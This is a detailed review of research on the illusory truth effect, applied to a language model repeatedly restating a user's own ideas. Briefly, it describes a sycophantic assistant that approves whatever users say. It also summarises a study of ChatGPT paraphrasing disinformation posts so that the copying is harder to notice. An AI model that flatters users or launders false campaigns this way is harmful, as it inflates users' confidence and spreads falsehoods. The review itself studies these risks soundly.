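Researchers often say that the illusory truth effect occurs even when people know a statement is false. They usually cite a 2015 paper by Fazio and colleagues, *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*. One of its examples is the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal, when most people know it is the cheetah. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, repetition raised ratings of false statements even when participants later gave the correct answer. Fazio reported in 2020, using different trivia, that knowledge again did not protect people from the effect.

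This means only that people rated such statements as truer, on average, than they would have without reading them before, not that they came to believe leopards are the fastest. Someone who goes from "definitely false" to "probably false" contributes to the effect but still rejects the claim. An average could also hide a few real conversions. It would rise by half a point if one reader in ten jumped from 1 to 6 and the others didn't move. Repetition does change some answers outright, since Ye and colleagues found an effect of similar size, 0.43, in studies with only two options, such as true and false. However, people were unsure about most of those statements.

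Researchers disagree about whether repetition also makes very implausible claims seem truer. Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2018 that it did not do so for statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square." A year later, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook published "Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements." Hassan and Barber cite the 2019 paper as evidence that the effect extends to highly implausible statements, while Ye and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that there is no reliable effect on extremely implausible ones.

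Rating scales make it hard to tell whether repetition affects belief in obviously false statements. A person who is certain that the Earth isn't square will choose the lowest rating, and could still choose it after becoming slightly less certain. Unchanged ratings could therefore mean either that repetition had no effect or that the effect was too small for the scale to record.

### Claims that agree or clash with a person's views

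Jiang and colleagues tested claims about climate, a subject people care about more than trivia. Their two experiments included 47 and 110 people who accepted climate science. Participants read claims typical of climate scientists and of climate sceptics, mixed with claims about the weather. Fifteen minutes later, they rated the truth of these claims, which they had seen only once, and of new ones.

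| Claim and experiment | New | Repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, first experiment | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Sceptic, second experiment | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.60 |
| Scientist, first experiment | 3.57 | 4.32 | 0.75 |
| Scientist, second experiment | 3.70 | 4.56 | 0.86 |

The midpoint of this six-point scale is 3.5. Ratings of sceptic claims rose towards it in the first experiment and slightly past it in the second, so participants became less sure that the claims were false without becoming confident that they were true. Ratings also rose among the 36 people most worried about climate change, from 2.97 to 3.50. Some participants may not have realised that a claim was sceptical, so Jiang and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to claims that participants themselves had classified as sceptical. Ratings in that analysis rose from an estimated 2.46 to 3.14, but the interval for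 the difference was wide and included zero.

These claims clashed with participants' views, but participants did not necessarily know them to be false. In the first experiment, half of the sceptic claims were true, so a participant who rated one of the true claims higher had moved closer to the facts, though not for a good reason.

The scientist claims are more relevant to the curated loop because users already agree with their own claims. Agreement did not prevent the effect, and the rise in truth ratings was larger for scientist claims than for sceptic claims in both experiments, although the difference was not significant. However, participants rated new scientist claims only just above the midpoint, so they supported the general position without being sure of the particular claims. A user exploring a half-formed idea may be similarly unsure, unlike one defending a settled conviction.

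The effect is less consistent for opinions. In the first experiment of *That's just like, your opinion, man*, repetition did not raise truth ratings of general opinions. Participants had labelled each statement as a fact or an opinion before rating any for truth. Among general opinions that they had correctly labelled, repeated ones received lower ratings than new ones, 3.78 against 3.99 on a seven-point scale. A second experiment with 185 people found the same reversal for general opinions and no effect for political ones.

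In a third experiment, 186 people sorted the statements by topic instead. This time, repetition raised ratings of general opinions from 4.67 to 4.79 and of political opinions from 4.71 to 4.83. So opinions can show the effect, but the rise of 0.12 points was below the 0.2 points that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that mattered. The data still couldn't rule out a true effect of 0.2 points.

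The reversal may partly reflect how people interpreted the question. Participants rated how "truthful" a statement was, and someone who had just labelled a sentence an opinion may have rated it low because it wasn't a fact, even if they agreed with it. A study of the loop would do better to ask users how strongly they agree with their claim, or how likely they think it is to be true, than how truthful it sounds.

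### What the statements leave out

In all of these experiments, participants rated claims that somebody else had written, mostly trivia. Henderson and colleagues started with 240 statements, tested them on other people, and kept the 128 with average ratings closest to the middle of the scale. A user who argues for their own idea, by contrast, already has reasons for it. Henderson and colleagues say that their results may not extend to strong prior beliefs.

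The participants also had little to gain or lose from being right. Low stakes can't fully explain the effect, because Ye and colleagues cite work in which it persisted when researchers paid people for accuracy. But a small payment for judging trivia is very different from having a plan or reputation depend on a claim. A manager who wants to break up a forty-person department may look harder for objections than someone rating a fact about giraffes, or may have more reason to ignore them.

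The climate experiments came closest to testing claims that matter to the reader, but they used only one exposure before the test. Jiang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether further repetition would keep raising belief in claims that people oppose. The experiments with up to 27 exposures used only trivia. None of these experiments measured what happens when people repeatedly read a claim that they wrote themselves and want to be true.

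## Experiments that vary the wording and the source of repeated claims

Most of the experiments described so far repeated the same sentence without naming a source. Several others varied the wording of repeated claims, the number of people making them, or the trustworthiness of the source. In the most direct of these experiments, neither new wording nor extra sources made repetition more convincing.

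### Three experiments with news headlines

Pillai and Fazio tested the effects of varying both wording and source in three experiments with 718 people in the United States. They chose 36 true news stories and found four headlines for each, all from different online sources. One headline read "A study found that an iPhone 12 can disable a cardiac rhythm management device." Another on the same story read "Cardiologists Find Apple iPhone 12 Magnet Deactivates Implantable Cardiac Devices." Both make the same point, but only the second mentions cardiologists or a magnet. A model's restatements of a user's idea can differ in similar details.

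In the first experiment, 262 people read 72 headlines, one at a time, and rated how interesting each was. Twelve stories appeared three times in the same words, and another twelve appeared three times in three different wordings. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the truth of 36 headlines on a scale from 1 to 6, including 12 about new stories. For the reworded stories, the test used a fourth wording that participants had not read, so any rise in those ratings came from having read about the story before.

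The second experiment kept the wording the same and varied the source. Each headline appeared beside a photograph of a person who had supposedly shared it online. Some headlines came from the same person three times, and others came from three different people. The third experiment varied both together, so that either one person repeated a headline verbatim or three people shared it in different words. Participants did not see the sources while they rated the truth of the headlines.

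| Experiment | New headlines | Less varied repetition | More varied repetition | Gain from variety (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wording (262 people) | 3.64 | 3.84 (same words) | 3.81 (three wordings) | -0.03 (-0.09 to 0.03) | 8.4 |
| 2: source (229 people) | 3.66 | 3.81 (one person) | 3.79 (three people) | -0.02 (-0.08 to 0.03) | 9.3 |
| 3: both (227 people) | 3.64 | 3.81 (one person, same words) | 3.82 (three people, three wordings) | 0.01 (-0.05 to 0.08) | 12.2 |

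Repetition raised ratings by 0.13 to 0.20 points in all six conditions, and variety made no detectable difference.

A Bayes factor of 8.4 means that the ratings were 8.4 times as probable if wording made no difference as they were if it made some difference. Calculating it requires an assumption about how large the difference is likely to be. Pillai and Fazio used the default setting, which puts half the probability on differences of more than about 0.7 standard deviations, while the entire effect of repetition in these experiments was about 0.3. The Bayes factors are therefore better evidence against a large effect of variety than against a small one.

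The intervals are more useful for ruling out small effects. Pillai and Fazio chose their sample sizes to detect a difference of 0.1 points, and all three intervals exclude a difference that large. But 0.1 points is more than half of the repetition effect, which was less than 0.2. In the third experiment, the data are compatible with a gain from variety of up to 0.08 points, almost half the effect of verbatim repetition by one person.

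Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. Pillai and Fazio acknowledge that in the first experiment, identical words may have been easier to perceive, while different words may have suggested that several outlets agreed. The second experiment avoids this problem by using the same words throughout, and using more people still had no additional effect. The third has the problem again because the three people also used different words. Exact cancellation seems unlikely, though, because other research has found that ease of perception has only a small effect on judgments of truth.

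### Counting the people who agree

A claim is usually better supported when three people make it separately than when one person makes it three times. Pillai and Fazio's participants may have ignored this difference partly because they didn't remember how many people had shared each headline. After rating the truth of headlines in the second experiment, they estimated how many different people had shared each of 12 headlines. Their average estimate was 1.92 for headlines shared by one person and 2.11 for headlines shared by three. The difference was 0.19, compared with the 2 that perfect memory would have produced, even though they had been instructed to pay attention to who shared what.

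Poor memory doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Pillai and Fazio looked separately at the 62 people who best distinguished the two kinds of headline. These participants also gave both kinds nearly equal truth ratings, 3.88 for headlines from one person and 3.90 for headlines from three. Even this group was far from accurate, though, and its estimates for the two kinds differed by an average of 0.95.

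In the third experiment, participants also estimated what percentage of social media users would believe each headline. They guessed 56.2% for new headlines, 60.0% for headlines that one person had repeated, and 59.9% for headlines from three people. Repetition made a claim seem more popular, whether it came from one person or three. Pillai and Fazio suggest that participants judged popularity partly by how easily they processed the headline. They cite a similar finding about opinions by Weaver and colleagues (2007), in which an opinion seemed more common after three repetitions than after one, even if all three came from the same source.

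Perceived consensus could therefore rise in a curated loop even if the user never thinks of the model as a second person. After an hour of restatements, the user may guess that more managers favour small teams than they would have guessed before, even though no manager has read the text. Judging by the results for headlines, the user's estimate would rise modestly, by about four people in every hundred.

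Participants may also have doubted that the people in the photographs believed the headlines they shared. When Pillai and Fazio asked why people had shared the headlines, only 11.5% of participants mentioned that the sharers believed them or thought them accurate. An assistant that opens with "You're right about small teams" expresses agreement much more clearly than a stranger who shares a headline, so additional sources might matter more when they openly agree. A person who repeats a headline three times may also seem confident in it, which Pillai and Fazio mention could raise belief without any consensus. This effect could have hidden an advantage of three sources over one.

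Before these experiments, Pillai and Fazio knew of only one paper, by Roggeveen and Johar (2002), on whether using several sources changes the effect of repetition. It found no effect in one study and a limited effect in another, and both had design problems. The first study also showed sources during the truth ratings, so a claim from a single source had less support but also looked more familiar on the screen. The second showed each participant either only repeated claims or only new ones, which weakens the effect of repetition.

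People do respond to agreement among sources in other settings. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes reported in 2022 that people were more confident in a claim when it came from several independent sources than when one source repeated it.

Researchers disagree about how well people notice when sources depend on each other. Pillai and Fazio cite the 2022 paper as evidence that people give less weight to agreement when the sources rely on the same data. They also cite a 2019 paper by Yousif, Aboody and Keil that describes people as failing to tell true consensus from false consensus.

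Participants in the 2022 work read the articles in a series on one topic, which made agreement easy to notice. A branching interface is more like that series than like Pillai and Fazio's scattered headlines, so its users might respond to apparent agreement even though the headline readers did not.

### Other tests of rewording

*The evasive truth* (Sasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a 1985 experiment in which Begg and colleagues found that seeing only part of a statement beforehand was enough to make people judge it truer. For example, reading the phrase "A hen's body temperature" later made it more believable that this temperature is about 104 degrees Fahrenheit. If this holds generally, a page of text about team size could make almost any claim about team size more convincing, including the opposite of the user's.

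Sasaki and colleagues looked for a similar effect and did not find one. They showed participants the topics of 20 statements ten times each, for 30 milliseconds at a time. For half of the 72 people in the main analysis, a visual mask made the words hard to see. The other half reported, on average, seeing them almost clearly or clearly. Neither group rated statements about those topics as truer than statements about new ones. The study differed from the 1985 experiment in that the words appeared very briefly and the participants were Japanese, a population in which the effect has rarely been studied. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that familiarity with a topic is enough to make a statement seem truer.

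Other researchers have repeated whole claims in new words. Pillai and Fazio describe studies by Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber in 2017 and by Vogel and colleagues in 2020, which used strict linguistic rules to write the paraphrases. For example, "The pigeon has a lifetime superior to that of a rabbit" became "A rabbit has a lifetime inferior to that of a pigeon." Verbatim and paraphrased repetition had similar effects on belief. These paraphrases kept many of the original words, but Pillai and Fazio's experiments led to the same conclusion with headlines that varied more in tone, detail and vocabulary.

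In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye and colleagues report an average Hedges' g of 0.63 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.91) when the gist of a claim is repeated in different words, and 0.36 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.44) when the claim is repeated verbatim. Taken at face value, rewording would make the effect about 75% larger.

These figures may be misleading. The gist average comes from only 16 effect sizes, compared with 350 for verbatim repetition, so a few unusual results could change it a lot. The two averages also come from largely different experiments, with different statements, tasks and delays, and neither is adjusted for those differences. Studies that used trivia, for example, would probably have a higher average than studies that used headlines, whatever the wording. When Ye and colleagues held the other features constant, the difference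 between gist and verbatim repetition was not statistically significant (p = .237).

The meta-analysis also covers only studies in which participants read a claim once before the test, then rated it in either the same words or new ones. Its comparison shows that the effect persists when the wording changes, but not whether ten different wordings are more convincing than ten identical ones, which is the question the loop raises.

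With 16 effect sizes, the meta-analysis could easily have missed a real difference, so its nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the two are equal. Pillai and Fazio's first experiment is better evidence because the same people rated both kinds of headline in the same session. In that experiment, the upper end of the interval is a 0.03-point advantage for rewording.

### Paraphrases written by a language model

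In the studies described so far, people wrote the paraphrases. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They were interested in "CopyPasta", a tactic in which many social media accounts post the same message. Readers may notice the copying and become suspicious, and a model could avoid this by rewording each post.

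Dash and colleagues took real posts from two false campaigns, #StopTheSteal, about the 2020 US election, and #Plandemic, which claimed that elites were using COVID-19 for profit and power. They had a version of ChatGPT paraphrase the posts. Its instructions, based on the rules of Silva and colleagues, were to keep the length and meaning, change as many words as possible, and reorder the parts. The paraphrases used a vocabulary about 44% more varied than that of the copies, and scored about 7% lower on a measure of similarity in meaning.

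The 1,200 participants read copies, paraphrases or unrelated control posts. In the copy and paraphrase groups, seven of the ten posts on a page repeated the campaign's message. After each page, participants rated the truth of the campaign's claims, estimated how many people believed them, and said how likely they were to share a post. The table gives the estimated differences between groups, with 95% intervals.

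| Outcome | Copies minus control | Paraphrases minus control | Paraphrases minus copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.01 (-0.15 to 0.16) | 0.13 (-0.02 to 0.29) | 0.11 (-0.02 to 0.24) |
| Perceived consensus | 1.20 (-0.28 to 2.68) | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 0.53 (-0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share | -0.19 (-0.30 to -0.08) | -0.06 (-0.17 to 0.06) | 0.08 (-0.01 to 0.18) |

People who read paraphrases perceived significantly more consensus than the control group did. Copies raised the estimate about two thirds as much. That increase was not significant, but the difference between copies and paraphrases was also far from significant, so these results don't show that rewording a claim makes it look more widely held than copying it does.

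The belief results are weak evidence about whether rewording strengthens the ordinary repetition effect, because the copies did not raise belief either. There were also no significant effects on belief in the broader story or in a related claim. Dash and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Participants rated the claims between 2.5 and 2.9 on a six-point scale, so most of them probably rejected the claims from the start. They also never rated repeated and new claims together, and the effect seems to depend on noticing that some statements are easier to process than others.

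A curated loop could have the same feature. If nearly everything on the page restates one idea, the user has little else to compare it with and may not notice how easy that idea is to process. A user who kept branches on several topics would notice more contrast.

In the study, paraphrases raised both belief in the exact claim and perceived consensus more among Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans already rated the exact claims higher in the control condition, at 3.93 on average compared with 2.01 for Democrats. Rewording might therefore raise belief more in people who are already close to agreeing, as a user would be when a model restates the user's own ideas. Paraphrases also raised perceived consensus more among people who were less familiar with a campaign.

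That would be important if it held up, but the evidence is weak. Dash and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and they looked at party and familiarity for every outcome but reported only the significant results. The interval for the party difference in belief runs from 0.005 to 0.603, so it barely excludes zero. The difference also comes from comparing paraphrases with control posts, so it doesn't show that paraphrases affected Republicans more than copies would have.

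New wording may make copying less obvious, but readers can still tell when seven posts out of ten push the same point. In the study, people were less willing to share the copied posts than people in the control group, and when participants wrote down what they remembered, some noted only that the messages were copied and pasted. But they thought the writers of both kinds of post were trying hard to persuade them, with ratings of 5.14 out of 6 for copies and 5.20 for paraphrases.

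Rewording could also make a false claim harder to correct. Dash and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gratton and colleagues, which reports that false information is harder to debunk after its gist is repeated in different words than after it is repeated verbatim. The two kinds of repetition could therefore raise belief equally at first but differ in how easily people change their minds afterwards.

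### Sources that readers trust or distrust

A user's trust in the model may matter more than how many sources its restatements seem to come from. Earlier research found that people give some weight to a source's credibility but easily forget the source. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment in which Law attributed marketing claims to either a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, participants rated the claims without seeing the sources. They rated claims from trustworthy sources higher, but only when they remembered the source. When they had forgotten it, they rated even claims from untrustworthy sources above new ones.

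Begg, Anas and Farinacci reported in 1992 that repetition makes statements seem truer even when their source has doubtful credibility. Nadarevic and colleagues point out that this experiment and Law's named the source only when people first read a statement, so the results depended heavily on memory. They therefore ran four experiments, three of which included repetition, to study the source and repetition together. In the first, 87 Norwegian students rated statements attributed to an expert body such as the University of Oslo, to a layperson with an unrelated occupation, or to nobody.

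Across the experiments, people gave higher truth ratings both to statements from credible sources and to statements they had seen before. The two effects were additive, so repetition raised ratings by about the same amount whatever the source. For example, if a credible source added 0.5 points and repetition added 0.3 (invented numbers), a repeated statement would gain 0.8 points from a credible source and 0.3 from a dubious one. Nadarevic and colleagues compared results across their experiments and suggest that making the source more noticeable might reduce the effect of repetition.

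A user who distrusts the model may therefore give a claim a lower rating to begin with but still be affected when the model restates it. Strong distrust can reverse the effect. In an exploratory analysis of 16 effect sizes, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of -0.73 when experimenters gave participants signs during the exposure phase that a source was unreliable, so people rated repeated statements below new ones. Some of these signs were very explicit, for instance that every statement in a female voice was false. Few people distrust a language model that much, since they know it makes mistakes but also rely on it for correct answers.

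Nadarevic and colleagues also tested statements that resembled an earlier one but had an incompatible meaning. These seemed less true, whatever their source. In a loop, a user who has read many restatements of their claim may therefore reject a continuation that contradicts it, even if it is correct, partly because it sounds wrong next to what they remember.

### Labels on text written by AI

In the largest experiment described here, telling people that a machine wrote a passage did little to make them more cautious. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message arguing for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A language model wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that their message came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from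 a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Although 92% of participants in the two labelled groups believed the label, labels did not significantly change the rise in support, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share. In the 2025 preprint, support in the AI-label group ended 0.11 points higher than in the group without a label, with an interval from -1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of the message's effect.

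The difference between the AI and human labels is less clear. Support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label, with an interval from -2.89 to 0.80. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who did not believe their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. Older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The same words may therefore sway a user slightly less when they come from a model than from an expert colleague, but the messages were persuasive under every label.

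Other studies have found a larger penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label said that AI had written them. In another, people preferred vaccine messages credited to a health authority over those labelled as AI-written. In a third, disclosing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but did not change how people rated the advice or whether they meant to use it. These results may be compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured changes in people's own opinions, since people can think less of a message because AI wrote it and still move towards its conclusion.

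The trial tested persuasion, though, with messages that gave evidence and cited experts. Each participant read one message once, on a subject that few people had strong views about. The trial therefore doesn't show whether a label would weaken the effect of restatements that contain no new reasons. More importantly, a label such as "written by AI" identifies who produced the words but not where the idea came from. It could even mislead a user whose ideas the model is restating, because it attributes the user's own claim to the model. A label such as "this passage repeats what you wrote" would be more useful, but none of these studies tried one.

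### One model and many wordings

Pillai and Fazio did not test one identified source repeating a claim in different words, which is the condition most like a chat or a curated loop. Neither the wording nor the number of sources mattered in any comparison, so the simplest prediction is that one model's rewordings raise belief about as much as verbatim repetition does.

The user in the invented session who reads 30 restatements has therefore had 30 exposures to the same idea, even if no two sentences match. New wording does not appear to multiply the effect or to protect the user from it, as it would if the effect depended on recognising particular words. The main uncertainty is what happens after many reworded repetitions, because the headline experiments stopped at three before the test, and the trivia experiments with up to 27 exposures used identical sentences.

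The participants in these experiments also hadn't come up with any of the claims themselves, including the story about the iPhone magnet, so they couldn't forget that an idea was their own. A user who forgets that a reworded idea was originally theirs could count it as outside support for what they already thought. Experiments with headlines cannot detect this mistake, because a headline reader is right to think the claim came from someone else.

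## Experiments on what readers do when they first meet a claim

Repetition has much less effect on people who judged whether a claim was true when they first read it. New wording and extra sources made little difference to the effect.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* compares three kinds of task that participants did when they first saw the statements. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.10 when they judged truth, with an interval from -0.03 to 0.23. It was 0.42 when they did something unrelated, such as rating how interesting a statement was, and 0.47 when they only read or listened. After Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, the effect was still smaller when participants judged truth, while unrelated tasks and plain reading did not differ significantly. These averages come from different experiments, so experiments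 that gave people different tasks with the same statements are better evidence.

### Checking a claim against memory

*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) reports four such experiments. In the third, 68 students read 100 statements, half of them false. One group rated how interesting each statement was, and the other rated how true it was. Immediately afterwards, both groups rated the truth of those statements and 100 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

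The analysis covered only the false statements. Some contradicted well-known facts, such as "The largest ocean on Earth is the Atlantic." Others, such as the claim that Billy the Kid's last name was Garrett (it was Bonney), contradicted facts that few people know. A multiple-choice quiz at the end showed which correct answers each student knew, about 44% on average. The fourth experiment repeated the procedure with 89 students and a two-day gap before the truth ratings. The table shows how much truer participants rated repeated falsehoods than new ones.

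| Task at first reading | Did the participant know the correct answer? | Effect in the same session | Effect after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | Yes | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Rating interest | No | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Rating truth | Yes | -0.12 (not significant) | -0.09 (not significant) |
| Rating truth | No | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Rating a claim's truth on first reading removed the illusory truth effect when participants knew the correct answer, but made no difference otherwise. Brashier and colleagues conclude that the task prompts people to search their memory, which helps only if they know the answer. In their first experiment, participants took longer to rate truth than interest (5.6 seconds against 4.1), but extra thought alone can't explain the protection, because it should also have helped with unfamiliar statements.

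Other researchers have found that judging whether a claim is true on first reading can protect people from the illusory truth effect, even when they have nothing to look up. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, used claims about products from invented brands. In one experiment, 527 people only read 60 claims, and in another, 519 people judged whether each claim was true. After about a minute of arithmetic, the readers rated repeated claims as truer than new ones, while the people who had judged truth rated both about equally.

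Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim attach a "true" or "false" tag to it in memory, and later retrieve the tag instead of relying on how easy the claim feels to process. Their experiments offer some support. They first presented each claim as advertising, as the result of a scientific study, or without a source. People who had judged the claims' truth at that stage later gave slightly lower ratings to the advertising claims, but the labels made no significant difference among people who had only read the claims. A label on a model's output may have little effect unless the user is already asking whether the text is true.

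People may also have repeated their earlier ratings to be consistent. They gave those ratings when the claims were new, so copying the ratings would hide the effect of repetition without making anyone better at resisting it. Brashier and colleagues told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

How long the protection lasts seems to depend on what the reader knows. For known falsehoods, it lasted at least two days, the longest gap Brashier and colleagues tested. It is less reliable for claims that people can't check from memory. In *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014) found no effect of repetition ten minutes after participants had judged truth, but Bell and colleagues report that the effect had returned a week later. Ye and colleagues write that the protection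 disappears after about two days, which doesn't fit Brashier and colleagues' results for known falsehoods.

### Choosing which continuation to keep

None of these participants chose text to keep, so any comparison with a curated loop is an inference. Of their tasks, rating interest is probably the closest to curating. A user who picks the liveliest of five continuations is judging style and has no reason to ask whether the passage is true. Curating for style should therefore leave the effect of repetition about as large as usual. Discarding a restatement because it is dull shouldn't reduce the effect, since the user has rejected the prose without examining the claim. In the invented session with small teams, this could apply to all 22 discarded restatements.

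Choosing a passage may also resemble deciding whether to share it. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, note that repetition had a larger effect in an earlier headline study where people first rated how funny the headlines were than in one where they rated their willingness to share them. They speculate that people decide what to share partly by the cues they use to judge truth. If so, a user who plans to publish the essay under their own name might be somewhat better protected from the effect of repetition than one who is using the model for fun.

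Brashier and colleagues cite an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which relating statements to personal events or feelings increased the illusory truth effect, compared with noting where the statements appeared on the screen. A user reading about their own idea probably relates it to their own life without being asked, so the effect could be larger when a model keeps restating that idea.

Experience in judging text may not protect readers much from the illusory truth effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, studied people who review problematic posts for technology companies, mostly in India and the Philippines. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the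 repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, rating accuracy at first exposure protected them against the effect for false headlines. Their training was not enough to protect them when they rated interest, so an experienced editor choosing continuations for style may be no safer than anyone else.

Suppose instead that a user selects continuations for correctness, and one says that a company built its product with four engineers. The user worked there and remembers forty. Asking whether the passage is true brings the right number to mind, as it did for the students who already knew the facts about oceans. The user can then reject the example, and will probably remember that it was wrong.

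The same question does less for the user's main claim. Recalling a fact can't settle whether small teams make better software, and a user who believes they do will probably answer yes. If Bell and colleagues are right about tags, the user then stores a "true" tag, which could keep their confidence high later. The question also comes later than it did in the experiments, where participants judged each statement when they first saw it. The user has already thought of the claim and written it down before the model returns it. The question is therefore more useful for the examples and statistics that the model adds, because the user is seeing those for the first time.

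### "Exactly right" as a sign of truth

In some experiments, researchers tell participants during the exposure phase whether a statement is true or false. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of -0.18 for statements with signs that they were false, which means people later rated them as less true than new statements. The average was 0.43 for statements with no such signs and 0.70 for those with signs that they were true.

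The increase from 0.43 to 0.70 is uncertain. With other features held constant, the difference was only just significant (p = .042), and it was no longer significant when Ye and colleagues filled in missing statistics with the highest observed values. The figure of 0.70 also combines the effect of repetition with the effect of being told that a statement is true. Someone who hears this from an experimenter has a reason to believe the statement, and would probably rate it higher even if repetition had no effect.

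Like these signs, a model's "exactly right" is a verdict that comes with the claim. But an experimenter knows the answers and marks only some of the statements as true, whereas a sycophantic assistant may approve of whatever the user says, which makes its approval almost uninformative. Users who take that approval as an informed verdict may still become more confident, mostly because they trust the assistant, though those who have seen it praise everything may ignore it. These studies didn't test a model's approval, and even accurate signs of truth had an uncertain effect, so we shouldn't assume that "exactly right" strengthens the effect of a restatement by as much as these averages suggest.

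The evidence that contradiction works is stronger, although the effect depends on how the contradiction is presented. In an exploratory analysis, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of -1.12 when participants learned at the end of the exposure phase which statements were false, and -0.57 for wording such as "it is unlikely that". Plain "false" labels had no reliable effect (average 0.04). The averages come from only five to seven effect sizes each, so their order could easily change. An assistant that restates the user's claim and then explains what is wrong with it would probably reduce belief in it. In a curated loop, though, a user can discard that reply and keep one that agrees.

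### Claims that come back as questions

A model can also repeat a claim without asserting it, for example by asking "Do small teams make better software than large ones?" Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, tested this kind of rewording in three experiments with little-known trivia. Participants saw either a statement, such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia," or the same content as a yes-or-no question.

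In the second experiment, 325 people each saw 20 items for 2.5 seconds apiece and then rated those and 20 new ones for truth. One group saw statements throughout, another saw questions throughout, and a third saw questions first but rated statements. The effect of repetition on truth ratings had a Cohen's d of 1.04 for the statement group and 0.31 across the two groups that saw questions first. Those two groups did not differ significantly, so the smaller effect came from seeing questions at first exposure. In the third experiment, 235 people saw a mixture of questions and statements. The effect was smaller overall, and about half as large for questions as for statements (0.16 against 0.31).

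These results don't fit the simplest fluency explanation well. In the first two experiments, people responded faster to repeated items than to new ones, and the gain in speed did not differ significantly between questions and statements. Questions seem to have reduced the effect on belief without making the repeated content harder to process. Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that a question may bring other possible answers to mind, or form weaker links in memory than a statement does. They also found that repetition made people more certain of their answers, but less so for questions than for statements. They caution that this doesn't establish what caused the smaller effect on belief.

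A model that asks about the user's claim may therefore strengthen the user's belief in it less than one that asserts it. The difference could be smaller than in the experiments, because participants had no prior opinion about lithium, while the user already has one about small teams. Much also depends on the kind of question. The experiments used neutral questions that participants didn't have to answer during the exposure phase, whereas "So you're saying small teams make better software?" attributes the claim to the user and invites a yes.

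The benefit may not last, either. Mattavelli and colleagues did not test people after a long delay, but they cite a 2006 paper by Pandelaere and Dewitte, which found that people sometimes misremember questions as statements. A user who reads the model's questions might remember some of them a month later as things the model said.

### Why warnings seem to work in some studies

Several experiments found that warnings reduce the effect. Brashier and colleagues report that Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz cut it in half by telling people in advance that they would see both true and false statements. Mattavelli and colleagues describe a study in which Nadarevic and Aßfalg explained the effect to participants and encouraged them to resist it, which reduced the effect modestly but didn't eliminate it.

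The meta-analysis found no significant benefit from warnings. The average effect was 0.34 when participants received a warning before or during the exposure phase and 0.44 when they did not. When the warning came before the test phase, the average was 0.38, compared with 0.37 without one.

The way Ye and colleagues selected and coded the studies explains much of the disagreement. They excluded conditions designed to reduce the effect, which probably removed the strongest warnings. Most of the warnings they counted were notices that some of the statements were false, and they also included studies that marked individual statements as true or false. They had no usable information about warnings at exposure for 162 of the 366 effect sizes, and only 41 of the rest clearly came from participants who had not been warned. With so few unwarned cases, from experiments that differed in many other ways,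 the meta-analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit of warnings. Ye and colleagues add that a warning may do little for people who are already judging whether statements are true, which would hide its benefit for others in the overall average.

Jalbert and colleagues varied the warning within their own research, so their result is better evidence that a warning can help. According to Ye and colleagues, the warning worked only when it accompanied the instructions for the first reading. A chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes is visible from the start, but it warns about the model's errors. A user who has just read their own opinion in the model's words may see no reason to look for one.

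## Experiments in which people repeat their own views or hear them repeated

People who state an opinion several times tend to hold it more strongly afterwards, and one pair of experiments suggests that this happens mainly when others take up their arguments. These experiments are closer than those with trivia and headlines to the case of a language model restating a user's ideas, because the participants already held the views. However, they measured how strongly people favoured or opposed something, not how true they thought a claim was.

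### Stating the same attitude several times

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, asked 150 students about 15 political issues, such as capital punishment and offshore oil drilling. In the first questionnaire, some issues appeared five times, some three times, some once and some not at all. The students then rated most of the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support". Downing and colleagues defined extremity as a rating's distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 to 14, so strong support and strong opposition count as equally extreme.

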